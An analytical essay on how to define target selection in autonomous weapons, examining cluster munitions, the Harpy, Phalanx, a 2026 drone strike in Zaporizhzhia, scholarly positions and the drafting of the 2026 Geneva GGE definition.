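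Suppose one of the twenty vehicles in the column is an ambulance. It has a hot engine and the shape of a vehicle, and a red cross on its roof probably makes no difference to a sensor that measures heat and height. If each skeet that fires picks a vehicle at random, the chance that at least one hits the ambulance is 40% when ten skeets fire and 87% when all 40 do. An officer approving a list could cross the ambulance off. With a CBU-105, she can only attack the column or leave it alone, and the Brimstone settings that Mulholland lists include no way to skip a particular vehicle either.

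Some evidence suggests that these weapons have harmed civilians, but it doesn't show how the skeets selected targets. The Open Source Munitions Portal, an online archive of weapons images, cites a Human Rights Watch finding that at least two civilians were wounded where forces used CBU-105s. The civilians might have been in a vehicle that a skeet attacked, or only near one.

A defender of group selection can reply that the fault lies with the commander, who should have looked for an ambulance before approving the attack. This is fair, since she could also have approved a single vehicle by mistake, and that would still have been her choice. But the reply holds only if she could have examined the vehicles, and it makes whether she counts as having selected them depend on how much she knew about the column.

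The commander's indifference about which tank in the column is hit doesn't by itself show that she selected the tanks that are hit. A commander who orders an attack on any tank in a box of 25 square kilometres may be just as indifferent, and may not know whether the box contains any. The commander who chose the column has evidence about the vehicles in front of the weapon. If a drone operator has looked along the road and seen twenty tanks and nothing else, the commander has good grounds for saying that she selected whichever ones the skeets hit. If she has only a radar report of twenty moving vehicles, she has selected a column without knowing that it consists of tanks.

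## Human choice of a target class and a search area

Under instruction 4, the commander chooses a target class (one type of tank) and a search area (the 25 km² box), possibly without evidence that the box contains such a tank. The weapon's software then determines whether to attack, what to attack and when. The ICRC treats this as typical of autonomous weapons. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises the ICRC as saying that the user doesn't choose or even know the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike.

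### The Harpy

The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s that destroys radars. Sari describes how it works, drawing partly on the manufacturer's account.

1. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are a class of military objective. They build a library of the signals these radars give off, and fix how certain a match must be.

2. The operators programme a loitering area and launch the weapon. They needn't know where any radar is.

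3. The Harpy flies to the area and circles there, searching for radar emissions.

4. It compares each emission it detects with the library.

5. If an emission matches, the Harpy dives on the source. No human confirms the target.

6. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy automatically aborts the attack.

Suppose the area contains three enemy radars whose types are in the library, and all three are silent when the Harpy arrives. It will probably attack the first one to switch on. The operators have made each of the three a possible target, but the enemy's behaviour and the weapon's software determine which one it hits. Under step 6, the crew of the targeted radar can stop the attack by switching it off. The people who launched the Harpy have no comparable control, since Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, class it as a weapon with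 no human supervising it.

The search area also helps describe the target. A signal can reveal what type of radar is transmitting, but two armies may have bought the same type. If the operators draw an area that includes a neighbouring country's radar of that type, nothing in the steps above would exclude that radar.

When Scharre and Horowitz were writing, the Harpy appeared to be the only weapon of this kind in service. The United States had developed LOCAAS to find tanks and Tacit Rainbow to find radars, but fielded neither. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) described a significant expansion in the production of loitering munitions. The campaign group added that many of them reportedly require an operator to approve each strike, in which case a person selects the target.

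### When the operator already knows of the radar

An anti-radiation missile uses guidance similar to the Harpy's, but when a pilot fires it at a radar she has already located, hitting a different radar is a mistake. People who launch a Harpy into an area they know nothing about have no particular radar in mind, so hitting any enemy radar in its library would not be a mistake.

Endurance helps explain why crews use the two weapons so differently. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a submarine crew in the Second World War would not have wasted an early homing torpedo by firing it into open ocean in the hope that it would meet a ship. The crew found a ship first. Launching without a known target is worthwhile when the weapon can wait for one to appear.

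Suppose a radar in the area transmits briefly at random moments, once every two hours on average. A missile whose seeker searches for one minute has less than a 1% chance of detecting the radar, so a sensible pilot would fire only if she had evidence that a radar was transmitting. According to a source that Sari cites, the Harpy can search for 2.5 hours, which would give it a 71% chance. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* gives the Harpy's endurance as up to nine hours, which would raise the chance to 99%.

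Still, whether a human has selected the target depends on how the weapon is used, not only on its model. Operators who have located a radar on a hilltop could send a Harpy to circle that hilltop, and they would then have a specific target. Conversely, Sari argues that if a crew widens a homing missile's settings so that the seeker can home in on any member of a class within a search area, the missile performs the same function as a Harpy.

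### Phalanx

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles and aircraft. The United States Navy brought it into service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. According to Sari, it searches for and detects targets, evaluates the threat they pose, tracks them, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed them, without operator input during the engagement.

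A ship's defensive gun can work in the same way as the Harpy. The crew choose a target class when they set the criteria for what the gun may fire at, which might include speed and heading. The search area is the space around the ship that the gun can cover, and it moves with the ship. There may be no missile within 500 km when the crew switch on the automatic mode. If one arrives an hour later, the gun fires because the missile meets the criteria, without anyone having decided to shoot at that missile.

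Speed is the reason for the arrangement. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 5 km in about 17 seconds. If three arrived together from different directions, a sailor who had to find, judge and approve each one would probably run out of time. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defensive weapons of this general kind. They note that human supervisors may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement, although they can stop the system from continuing.

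Phalanx itself makes every choice between individual objects, yet it has caused much less alarm than armed drones that search for vehicles. Sari observes that forces have so far used such systems mainly against objects that are military by nature, in places where civilians are mostly absent. A fast object diving at a warship in mid-ocean is very likely to be a missile, but the same criteria would be less reliable near a busy airport.

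The United Kingdom told the GGE in 2018 that Phalanx can detect a target using parameters its controller has specified, but can't both detect and select one by its own reasoning. On that view, the human who set the parameters seems to have selected the target. Even if so, the human selected a description rather than a particular missile.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone and about five others flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. A New York Times investigation published on 24 August reported that operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones transmitted no radio signals and had no link to the operators. As one of them approached, its software reportedly chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks it had been trained to recognise.

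The drone missed its target and flew into the wall of an apartment building. The explosion fatally injured three people who were sheltering nearby. One of them, Tetiana Bubynets, was 19 and studying accounting. She died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

Same-day reports give lower death tolls. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* reported two dead and nine wounded. Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* reported one dead and ten wounded, including a child, and quoted the regional governor as saying that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning. The strike was therefore one of several that day, and the early figures for the wounded may cover more than one strike.

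#### What the wreckage showed

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believe the drones chose their own targets. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Inside them, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which are sold to students and hobby developers from $249. The computers were unencrypted, so specialists could read their contents. They found images of the terrain, which the drones could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of object the drones had been trained to recognise and attack.

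The code is the most important part of this evidence, because software trained to recognise propane tanks would have no obvious purpose in a drone that only flew to a fixed point. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone selects targets, because it might be following a programmed route. The terrain images are also consistent with a programmed route, since a drone could navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures and then dive at a fixed point without choosing a target.

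The identification of the hardware has support from outside Ukraine. The reporters saw two wrecked drones and photographed the module inside each, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product. The account of what the software did comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who had direct access to the wreckage but work for or live in a country under attack by the drones' makers. Outlook India reports that Russia has not publicly confirmed the finding.

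The evidence about the drone that killed three people is also weaker than the evidence about the drones that reporters saw. According to Meduza, Ukrainian experts examined the fatal drone's wreckage along with that of others, but the New York Times article doesn't show it. The place where it exploded is weak evidence of its target, because a drone heading for either a propane tank or preset coordinates could have hit that wall by mistake. This is presumably why the reports call propane tanks only the probable target.

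Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous targeting. Rzeczpospolita reports her as saying that, if the findings were confirmed, the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Hindustan Times reports her view without that condition. The conditional version is safer because the evidence makes it likely that Russia sent drones able to choose their own targets into Zaporizhzhia, but somewhat less certain that the fatal drone had chosen its own target.

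#### Why choosing the station was not enough

The operators seem to have chosen a particular petrol station, which sounds much more specific than a 25 km² box. One could argue that the station was the target and that the software chose only where to strike it, as a missile chooses its point of impact on a tank. Meduza's description gives this some support, because it says the operator programs a flight towards "a specific target, such as a gas station". But Hindustan Times reports that operators sent the same drones to an area without designating a target.

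Whether the human who sent the drone to the petrol station selected its target depends on which objects the software would have accepted. A petrol station contains pumps, storage tanks, parked cars and perhaps a delivery lorry, along with the people using them. According to Rzeczpospolita, local authorities said that the Russian tests near the city had targeted fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as stations. If the drone could attack any object in those categories, sending it to the station did not determine which object it would dive at, and therefore who would be nearby.

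The choice of the station may also have left open whether the object had to belong to it. Suppose a house 80 metres away has a propane tank in its yard, and the drone arrives slightly off course and detects that tank first. Software that recognises propane tanks would have no basis for rejecting it unless someone had also programmed the station's boundary into the drone. The published accounts don't mention such a boundary. If there was none, the station served more as the centre of a search area than as a target.

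The operators would have made a more specific choice if they had designated one tank on a video screen. Both armies routinely use software that takes over for the last seconds of an attack once an operator has designated a target this way. Such a drone could still have hit the apartment building, because steering can fail whoever picks the target. Neither the operators nor the software is reported to have chosen the building's wall as a target. The deaths therefore show how dangerous the attack was, but they are poor evidence that the software misidentified its target.

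Hindustan Times notes that the two kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. Investigators could look for that difference in Zaporizhzhia because the module was unencrypted, but the next module may be encrypted.

Ukraine has also been testing drones like these. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reported no known deaths from those tests.

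### The Kargu-2 and the V2U

In another well-known case, the public evidence doesn't show what the human chose. The United Nations panel's report on Libya described Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and, according to Tan in Just Security, maintains that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

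Before a drone attacked without a data connection, an operator might have picked out a lorry on video before the link failed, chosen a convoy and left the drone to pick a vehicle, or sent the drone to search a stretch of road for anything that looked like a military vehicle. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests a search, but we can't tell from it what instructions anyone gave.

The V2U, the Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence describes as able to select its own targets, raises the same difficulty. Investigators have found Nvidia Jetson modules in it, and Rzeczpospolita lists it among the drones that Russia is reportedly testing around Zaporizhzhia. This is fair evidence of the drone's capabilities, but not of what the human had chosen on any given flight.

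### Class, area, time and surroundings

An order leaves more of the choice of target to the machine when more objects could satisfy it. The number of such objects rises with the breadth of the target class, the size of the search area and the time allowed.

Suppose tanks of one type are scattered at random, averaging one per 10 km². Five an hour drive into a search box of 25 km², and one an hour drives into a box of 1 km², because its perimeter is a fifth as long. Military vehicles of all kinds are assumed to be ten times as common as these tanks. The table gives the chance that none, exactly one, or several objects meet the target description at some point during the search.

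| Order | Average number of matches | None | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of tank, 1 km², 6 minutes | 0.2 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| One type of tank, 1 km², 30 minutes | 0.6 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Any military vehicle, 1 km², 6 minutes | 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| One type of tank, 25 km², 30 minutes | 5 | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| One type of tank, 25 km², 6 hours | 32.5 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
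| Any military vehicle, 25 km², 30 minutes | 50 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

With the narrowest order, the weapon will rarely have to choose between two tanks. But the commander doesn't know whether the search area contains a tank, and four times out of five it won't, so the weapon must still detect whether one is there. With the broadest order, something is almost certain to match, and a single missile will hit one of about 50 matching vehicles. The commander has ruled out civilian vehicles and everything outside the search area, but has done almost nothing to decide which of the 50 is hit.

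In the six-hour search, 30 of the 32.5 tanks arrive after the search begins, so even a perfect survey of the box at launch would miss most of the possible targets. The surroundings can also change, since a road that was empty at dawn may be full of cars by noon.

A broad class also gives the software more kinds of decision to make. The Harpy recognises a radar by its emissions, the same feature that defines the class. Sari contrasts the Harpy with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns what a type of target looks like and compares that with its camera images. In standard use, the operator assigns a particular target to each bomb. The manufacturer lets the user's rules determine whether a bomb may attack something else if it can't find that target.

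Sari then imagines sending such a weapon to search an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. It would have to sort what it found into classes, rank the matches, divide its attack among them and keep track of each one until impact. It would also judge by appearance, and other vehicles can look like self-propelled guns.

This makes it important to know what else is in the area. The narrowest order in the table covers an average of 0.2 real tanks. If the software recognises every tank but also mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank, then in open country with two civilian vehicles in the square kilometre, it will accept an average of 0.02 civilian vehicles, and about one in eleven of the objects it accepts will be civilian. With the same order and software in a town with 200 civilian vehicles in the same space, it will accept an average of two, and about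 ten in eleven of the objects it accepts will be civilian. Stop Killer Robots gives a similar reason for the human approval step on many loitering munitions. It says that uncertainty about when and where force will be used is especially troubling on land, where there are so many different people and objects.

An order to attack any tank in the yard behind the mill might fit exactly one tank, but that alone doesn't mean the commander selected it. If a drone has just shown her that tank, she has selected it and described it indirectly. If she chose the yard because tanks often stop in places like it, she learns that a tank was there only when the weapon hits it.

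Often she will know something in between. A scout may have heard an engine in the yard, or an analyst may estimate an 80% chance that a tank is there. Good evidence can bring her close to having selected a particular tank, even if she hasn't seen it. Such evidence may allow her to make the box smaller, but making it smaller does not give her the evidence.

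## Arguments over whether choosing a class is choosing a target

The dispute over target classes is largely about whether wanting a missile to hit some tank, whichever that turns out to be, is enough to count as selecting a target. A commander with no evidence of a tank in the yard can't want anything more specific. If a drone has shown her one, she can want the missile to hit that tank.

### That tank and some tank

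One way to tell the two wishes apart is to ask the commander which tank she means. She can point to it on the screen if she wants to hit that tank, but she can only repeat the description if she wants to hit some tank. The wishes also differ if the yard is empty. She can still want the missile to hit some tank there, although she will be disappointed, but she can't want it to hit that tank, because there is no tank for her to mean.

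"She wants to hit a tank" can mean that the commander wants to hit a particular tank or that she wants to hit any tank, so the two wishes are easy to confuse. Under instruction 4, she wanted the missile to hit something of that type, and it happened to hit this tank. After the strike, we can't infer that she wanted to hit this tank just because she wanted to hit a tank and this is one.

In these terms, instruction 1 is about that tank, while instructions 4 and 5 are only about some tank or some vehicle. Instruction 3 combines the two, since the commander wants to hit that column but will accept some tank in it. Instruction 2 may be about each of those six tanks, or about some four of them.

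Moyes makes a related distinction between weapons that apply force to a "what" and weapons for which a commander has fixed "where and when". The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a commander who orders a shell to land on a crossroads at noon has fixed where and when but may have no particular object in mind.

This clarifies what the commander wanted, but it doesn't settle whether a human selected the target, because people can still disagree about how specific her wish must be.

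### Choosing the class is enough

On the most permissive view, the commander selects the target when she chooses its class, because humans write the criteria and the software only applies them. If the software hits a tank of the type she specified, it has followed her instructions exactly.

The best argument for this view starts from the philosopher Nathan Wood's point, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), that the law of armed conflict defines attacks as "acts of violence". Only agents can act, and a weapon is not an agent, so it executes processes on behalf of the person who deployed it, as a guided missile follows its program or a shell follows its trajectory. By contrast, Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people* (2023) describes the same mechanism as an algorithm making the decision to use force when sensor data match the target profile.

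Wood illustrates his point with an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians usually work alongside the military staff. The attacker could drop a bomb that would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons. The drone would probably kill three to five civilians by mistake, for example by misidentifying a broom as a rifle. Wood argues that the attacker is targeting the command centre in both cases.

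That is a natural description of the bombing, because the bomb destroys the building, but the drone leaves the building standing and shoots people one at a time. If it kills a cleaner holding a broom and spares the colleague beside her, the software's criteria and what its camera recorded explain the difference, not the attacker's choice of building. Wood himself writes that the drone "explicitly targets" some of these civilians.

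Wood keeps the usual definition of autonomous weapons as weapons that select and engage targets, and he includes anti-radiation missiles and ships' defensive guns among them. He therefore does not conclude that humans select all the targets. He supports the premise that machines don't make decisions, but not the view that choosing a class is enough to count as choosing a target.

SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports a legal debate that is closer to this question. The law prohibits attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective". Some argue that a class of targets can be specific enough, while others argue that for autonomous weapons the objective must be one specific target. This debate is about which attacks are lawful, so someone could accept a class as a lawful objective without saying that a human selected each member of it.

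The argument from Wood's premise also has a gap. If software cannot choose a tank, it doesn't follow that the commander chose the tank, because it may be that no one did. A lottery machine, for example, is not an agent and decides nothing in Wood's sense. The organisers choose the rules, such as six balls out of 49, and somebody presses the button. But if ball 17 comes out, it would be false to say that the organisers, or anyone else, chose 17.

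Much of Wood's argument is about who is responsible when a weapon kills civilians, and he is right that the weapon can't be. But people are often responsible for results they didn't select. Someone who digs a pit across a footpath is responsible for whoever falls in, despite not selecting that person. The commander can likewise be fully responsible for a strike under instruction 5 even if she never selected the vehicle.

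If choosing a class were enough, a human would have selected the target under all five instructions. A human would also have selected the radars that a Harpy attacks and the missiles that Phalanx shoots down. Sari notes a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons match what they sense against a profile that operators have defined, rather than defining their own target sets. On the permissive view, the term "autonomous weapon" would therefore cover almost nothing. One possible exception is a weapon that keeps learning after activation, because it might end up attacking things that fit no description a human wrote. Such weapons worry the ICRC (2026) because their users may be unable to predict what they will do.

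A defender could consistently accept this result and reserve "autonomous" for future machines that invent their own criteria. But officials would still need to distinguish a missile that pursues one chosen tank from one that searches a valley for any tank, so they would need another term.

### The human must have particular targets in mind

The ICRC takes a much stricter view. According to its *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2020), after a person activates or launches an autonomous weapon, the weapon itself triggers a strike when its sensor data fits a generalised "target profile". The user therefore "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)" or the precise timing or location of the strike.

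The ICRC's best argument, made in its 2026 paper, is that the rules on attacks presuppose human judgment about a specific context, and that humans cannot delegate these judgments to a machine process. A commander who knows only that her missile may hit some tank cannot consider whether that tank's crew are surrendering or a school bus is stuck behind it. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* adds the moral argument that preserving human agency and responsibility requires a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack.

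Scharre and Horowitz included a similar requirement in their 2015 definitions. They define selecting a target as deciding that a particular target, or a specific group of targets, is to be attacked. A weapon is autonomous if it is meant to select and engage targets when no human has made that decision about them. Unlike the ICRC, they wanted to distinguish new weapons from the many guided munitions that armed forces already used.

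The ICRC's account and Scharre and Horowitz's definition give the same result for most of the five instructions. Under instruction 1, the commander has chosen the tank and knows which one it is. Under instructions 4 and 5, she has chosen only a description, so the weapon selects the target.

Scharre and Horowitz may disagree with the ICRC about the column in instruction 3. Scharre and Horowitz accept the choice of a specific group, so by their account the commander has selected the target even though she doesn't know which tanks the missile will hit. Read literally, the ICRC's account suggests that she hasn't, because she neither chooses nor knows the specific tank. But the ICRC also writes "target(s)", and one could reply that the column is the target. Instruction 2 raises a milder version of the problem, since the commander knows all six tanks but may not know which four the missiles will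 hit.

A commander could also satisfy the requirement too easily. The crew who fired into crowded water with a ten-minute-old position had a particular warship in mind, but a seeker that couldn't tell ships apart would probably have hit a different ship. Having a target in mind therefore can't be enough. The human's choice must also make the weapon likely to hit that target. The ICRC's phrase about a direct and close connection fits this condition well.

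Requiring this connection to be perfect, however, would reclassify some long-accepted weapons as autonomous. CNAS (2021) describes how the United States military came to deploy munitions that could complete an attack by themselves once a human had fired them. A homing torpedo or an anti-ship missile may encounter a second ship. If that possibility were enough to make the weapon autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, its classification would depend on how many other ships were nearby.

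Supporters of the strict view could accept this. Gubrud objects to treating such homing weapons as semi-autonomous, and Wood counts homing torpedoes as autonomous weapons while arguing that armed forces can use them lawfully. Calling a weapon autonomous doesn't prohibit it unless a rule prohibits weapons classed that way. But states that have used homing weapons for decades are unlikely to accept a treaty that might restrict these weapons because of how it defines autonomy.

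The alternative is to loosen the requirement so that a human counts as having selected the target if the weapon is very likely to hit the one she chose. This is more sensible, but it again raises the question of how likely a hit must be.

The disagreement can be hard to see when a target is called "preselected". Heller lists Russia's Lancet among drones used as autonomous weapons, and describes it as circling a predetermined area before it engages "a preselected target" without human intervention. This could mean that the operator had picked out one particular howitzer, for example, or only that the operator had chosen howitzers as a class. Scharre and Horowitz would say that a human selected the target in the first case and that the drone selected it in the second.

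### The line has little value

One could also abandon the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Dan Saxon (2016) writes in *A human touch* that it is becoming "a distinction without a difference". His example is LRASM, an anti-ship missile that the United States calls semi-autonomous. It can fly hundreds of miles after release, then identify and destroy a target without human oversight.

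Saxon's reason is that the line is becoming harder to see. That is a good reason to expect disputes about particular weapons, but it doesn't show that there is no difference. A crew aiming at one ship is doing something different from a crew hoping its missile will find any ship, though it may be hard to say exactly when a missile with an old position report stops attacking the ship its crew chose and starts attacking whatever it finds.

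The LRASM example is also incomplete because it describes what the missile does after release, while the directive's definition depends on what a human selected. Two LRASMs could make identical flights without human oversight, one towards a ship that the crew had identified and the other towards a patch of sea where the crew hoped to find a ship. A human would have selected only the first missile's target.

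A better argument for Saxon's conclusion is that the label is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. In Wood's command centre example, the bomb hits a building that a human selected and kills all five to ten civilians inside. The drone selects people itself and is expected to kill three to five. If the aim is to protect civilians, knowing that a human selected the bomb's target does not help much in choosing between the two weapons. Wood argues that using the bomb would be illegal if the drone could do the job with less harm.

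The danger also varies with the surroundings, even if the order and the label stay the same. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that may mistakenly attack nearby civilian construction vehicles. TNSR's *The Principle of Distinction in the Autonomous Age* (2026), a podcast episode about Wood's article, summarises him as arguing that we must move past catch-all terms and study the problems of specific systems. Sari cites Yasmin Afina's 2024 doctoral thesis, which similarly urges scholars to "move past definitional concerns".

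This is good advice for a lawyer assessing one attack, but it is much less useful for an official who has to decide whether a new missile needs senior review before anyone has built it. She needs a general rule for which missiles to send to review, because she can't assess each future use when those uses may be ten years away and in countries nobody has thought of. A treaty also needs a general rule, since states must know which weapons it covers before they can apply its limits.

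A threshold can work even if some cases near it are hard. The rule could require review of any missile whose seeker is likely to encounter several objects that match its instructions. Some harmless missiles would then be reviewed unnecessarily, but officials might accept that in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. The five instructions also show that not every case is hard, since few people would struggle to distinguish an order to hit the tank on the screen from an order to hit any military vehicle within 25 km².

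Saxon uses the category himself. His dissertation, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and attack targets" without further intervention by a human operator. The chapter in *A human touch* adopts the directive's very similar definition.

He also predicts that faster technology and the pursuit of military advantage will eventually make the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" ineffective and irrelevant. If he is right, the line between the categories may become more important, because a vague standard that applies to every weapon is easy to weaken as fighting speeds up. A rule that certain kinds of weapons must go to senior officials before development is harder to ignore, although officials can still argue about which weapons it covers.

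### Selection is shared

Sari rejects an assumption behind much of this argument, namely that either the human or the machine selects the target. He distinguishes identification, which produces information about an object, such as whether it is a tank, from selection in the narrow sense, which is a decision to pursue one object over others.

Humans do part of both activities before they launch an autonomous weapon. They build the profile that the weapon will use to identify tanks, and they decide that tanks are worth attacking. The weapon does the rest when it searches the valley, matches an object to the profile and commits to a strike. Sari concludes that neither activity is fully automated, even in an autonomous weapon. He cites a 2020 book by the legal scholar Tim McFarland to support the view that target selection can combine human and machine inputs.

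Sari argues that a weapon is not autonomous if humans do all the identifying of targets and software does all the choosing among them, or the reverse. If humans find and identify each tank, for example, and the software then approves strikes according to rules the humans wrote in advance, the weapon is in effect attacking targets that humans have preselected. The same is true if the software identifies the tanks and humans make every choice among them.

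Sari therefore proposes that definitions of autonomous weapons treat identification as part of selection, and that they distinguish the many tasks in selecting a target by whether humans perform them before activation or leave them to the system.

This approach deals well with the person who presses "confirm" without looking. Sari takes seriously the worry that if a weapon is autonomous only when it identifies, selects and engages targets by itself, a manufacturer could escape the definition by adding a button at the selection stage. An account of who did the work would show that the person at the button had not found, checked or compared anything.

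The next table applies the idea to the five instructions. It treats the tank in instruction 1 as remaining in view throughout the attack.

| Instruction | Who describes the target | Who finds it | Who judges that it fits | Who chooses among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This tank | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. These six tanks | Human | Human, though the machine must find them again | Human | Machine, if there are too few missiles |
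| 3. That column | Human | Human finds the column, machine finds the tanks | Human for the column, machine for each vehicle | Machine |
| 4. Any tank of one type in the box | Human | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 5. Any military vehicle in the box | Human | Machine | Machine | Machine |

This is more informative than asking whether a human was involved, because a human wrote the description in every row. It also explains why the column is so hard to classify. The human finds and judges the group, while the machine finds and judges its members.

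Sari's approach describes the division of tasks, but its weakness is that it doesn't establish how much human input is enough. Two people could read the row for the column, agree on who performed each task, and still disagree about whether a human or the weapon selected the target.

Sari does classify the clearest cases, excluding a weapon sent against one preselected target and including a weapon that searches an area for members of a category. But he bases this on the meaning of selecting, which requires a choice between alternatives, and not on the division of labour alone. The searching weapon is his main example of a wide middle range in which humans do some of the selecting and the weapon does the rest, and his approach sets no minimum share for either. This matters less for his purpose, which is to work out who must carry out each part of the legal duty to verify a target, than it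 would for a definition, which has to put each weapon on one side of a line.

Counting tasks would not draw that line. Instructions 4 and 5 have identical entries in the last four columns, although instruction 5 leaves the machine far more objects to choose from. With a list of 6,000 approved targets and four missiles, the entries would be the same as for instruction 2. The machine would have only one main task, but that task would almost entirely determine which four vehicles the missiles hit.

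## The line drawn in the Geneva text of 2026

An international agreement on autonomous weapons needs a definition that settles which weapons it covers. States have spent years looking for one in the GGE, which adopts texts by consensus, so any party to the Convention can block a result. From 2024 to 2026, the Group's task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

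On 4 September 2026, the Group adopted its report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to it. The report is not a treaty. France reminded other delegations of this on 3 September, and Portugal added that they were not "codifying or developing new international law", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which consists of automatic transcripts that are not official records. Paragraph 25, which describes the weapons concerned, is therefore not binding, but states will probably start from its wording if they write a treaty.

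### What paragraph 25 covers

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the opening of the paragraph, under which a lethal autonomous weapon system combines at least one weapon with technological components, all "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Under sub-paragraph (b), a system still meets the definition even if people use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy an empty vehicle.

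Under sub-paragraph (a), a system stays inside the definition if a human has determined only "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The sub-paragraph makes an exception when "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" determine the specific target or a "specific group of targets". Singapore read out a draft of the exception in these terms on 1 September, and the Chair referred to both kinds of human choice when he explained the paragraph on 4 September, a few hours before the Group adopted it.

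The exception covers more people than the United States directive, which requires an "operator" to have selected the target. In the Geneva text, a planner, a commander or the crew can make the choice, so a target still counts as selected by a human when a headquarters picks it and sends it to a crew.

### A repair to the word "identify"

Sub-paragraph (a) grew out of a dispute over the word "identify". The Chair's draft of May 2025 described a system that can "select and engage" a target. According to Sari, the Chair left out "identify" because he took identifying a target to be part of selecting it. Some states replied that these were two distinct phases of targeting, and that merging them could blur the boundary between such systems and weapons the Group wasn't discussing.

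When delegations considered putting "identify" back, they turned out to mean different things by it. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that some meant recognising an object that matches a target profile, while others meant writing the profile. Sari finds both uses in the record, along with three others: detecting that something is there, confirming that it is the one intended target, and judging that it is a lawful target.

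If identifying a target means writing its profile, neither a Harpy nor a missile sent to find any tank within a set area identifies its target, because humans wrote the profile. The ICRC warned that this reading would exclude many autonomous weapons from the definition, since they cannot set their own profiles.

The ICRC proposed a compromise in September 2025. The text would include "identify", say that it means matching a person or object to a profile, and add that a system stays inside the definition even when an operator has set the targets in its program. Read literally, that last clause could have kept a missile inside the definition even when its crew had chosen one particular tank.

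The Chair's next draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, kept "identify" but dropped its definition. It also shortened the clause, so that a system still fell within the definition of LAWS when an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". This guarded against the reading that writing a target profile takes a system outside that definition, but the clause did not address a human who chooses a particular target.

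### How the exception for specific targets developed

In March 2026, some delegations objected that the December clause could extend to fire-and-forget and homing missiles that armed forces already used lawfully. Six months earlier, the United States had argued that missiles which lock on after launch should stay outside the definition. The Chair circulated a revised text on the night of Wednesday, 4 March, for delegations to discuss the next morning (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). According to Sari, this revision introduced the exception, which excluded a system from the definition when the personnel behind the attack chose "the specific target(s) to be engaged by the system".

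On 5 June, the Chair changed this to "the specific target or group of targets". The addition matters when a commander orders a missile attack on a column of tanks. Under the March wording, one could argue that she had chosen no specific tank and that the missile was therefore autonomous. With the addition, choosing the column is enough. But "group of targets" was also loose enough that someone might have argued that it covered "all the tanks in this valley".

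The Chair then suggested adding "specific" before "group". The ICRC (2026) had urged states in August not to weaken the definition or reduce its scope, and at the final session it asked for "group of specific targets" instead. According to the United Nations transcript for 31 August, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh supported the ICRC's word order, and New Zealand called it a potentially helpful clarification. Bangladesh explained that a "specific group of targets" might let the system pick out individual targets within a broader category, whereas in a "group of specific targets" a human has determined each one.

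Under Bangladesh's wording, a commander would have met the exception by approving six tanks one by one, but not by approving a column without considering its members individually. South Korea agreed with the Chair that moving the extra "specific" would make it redundant. Spain thought the word added nothing and would accept it only where the Chair had put it. The text kept the Chair's word order, which allows a human to choose a group as a whole.

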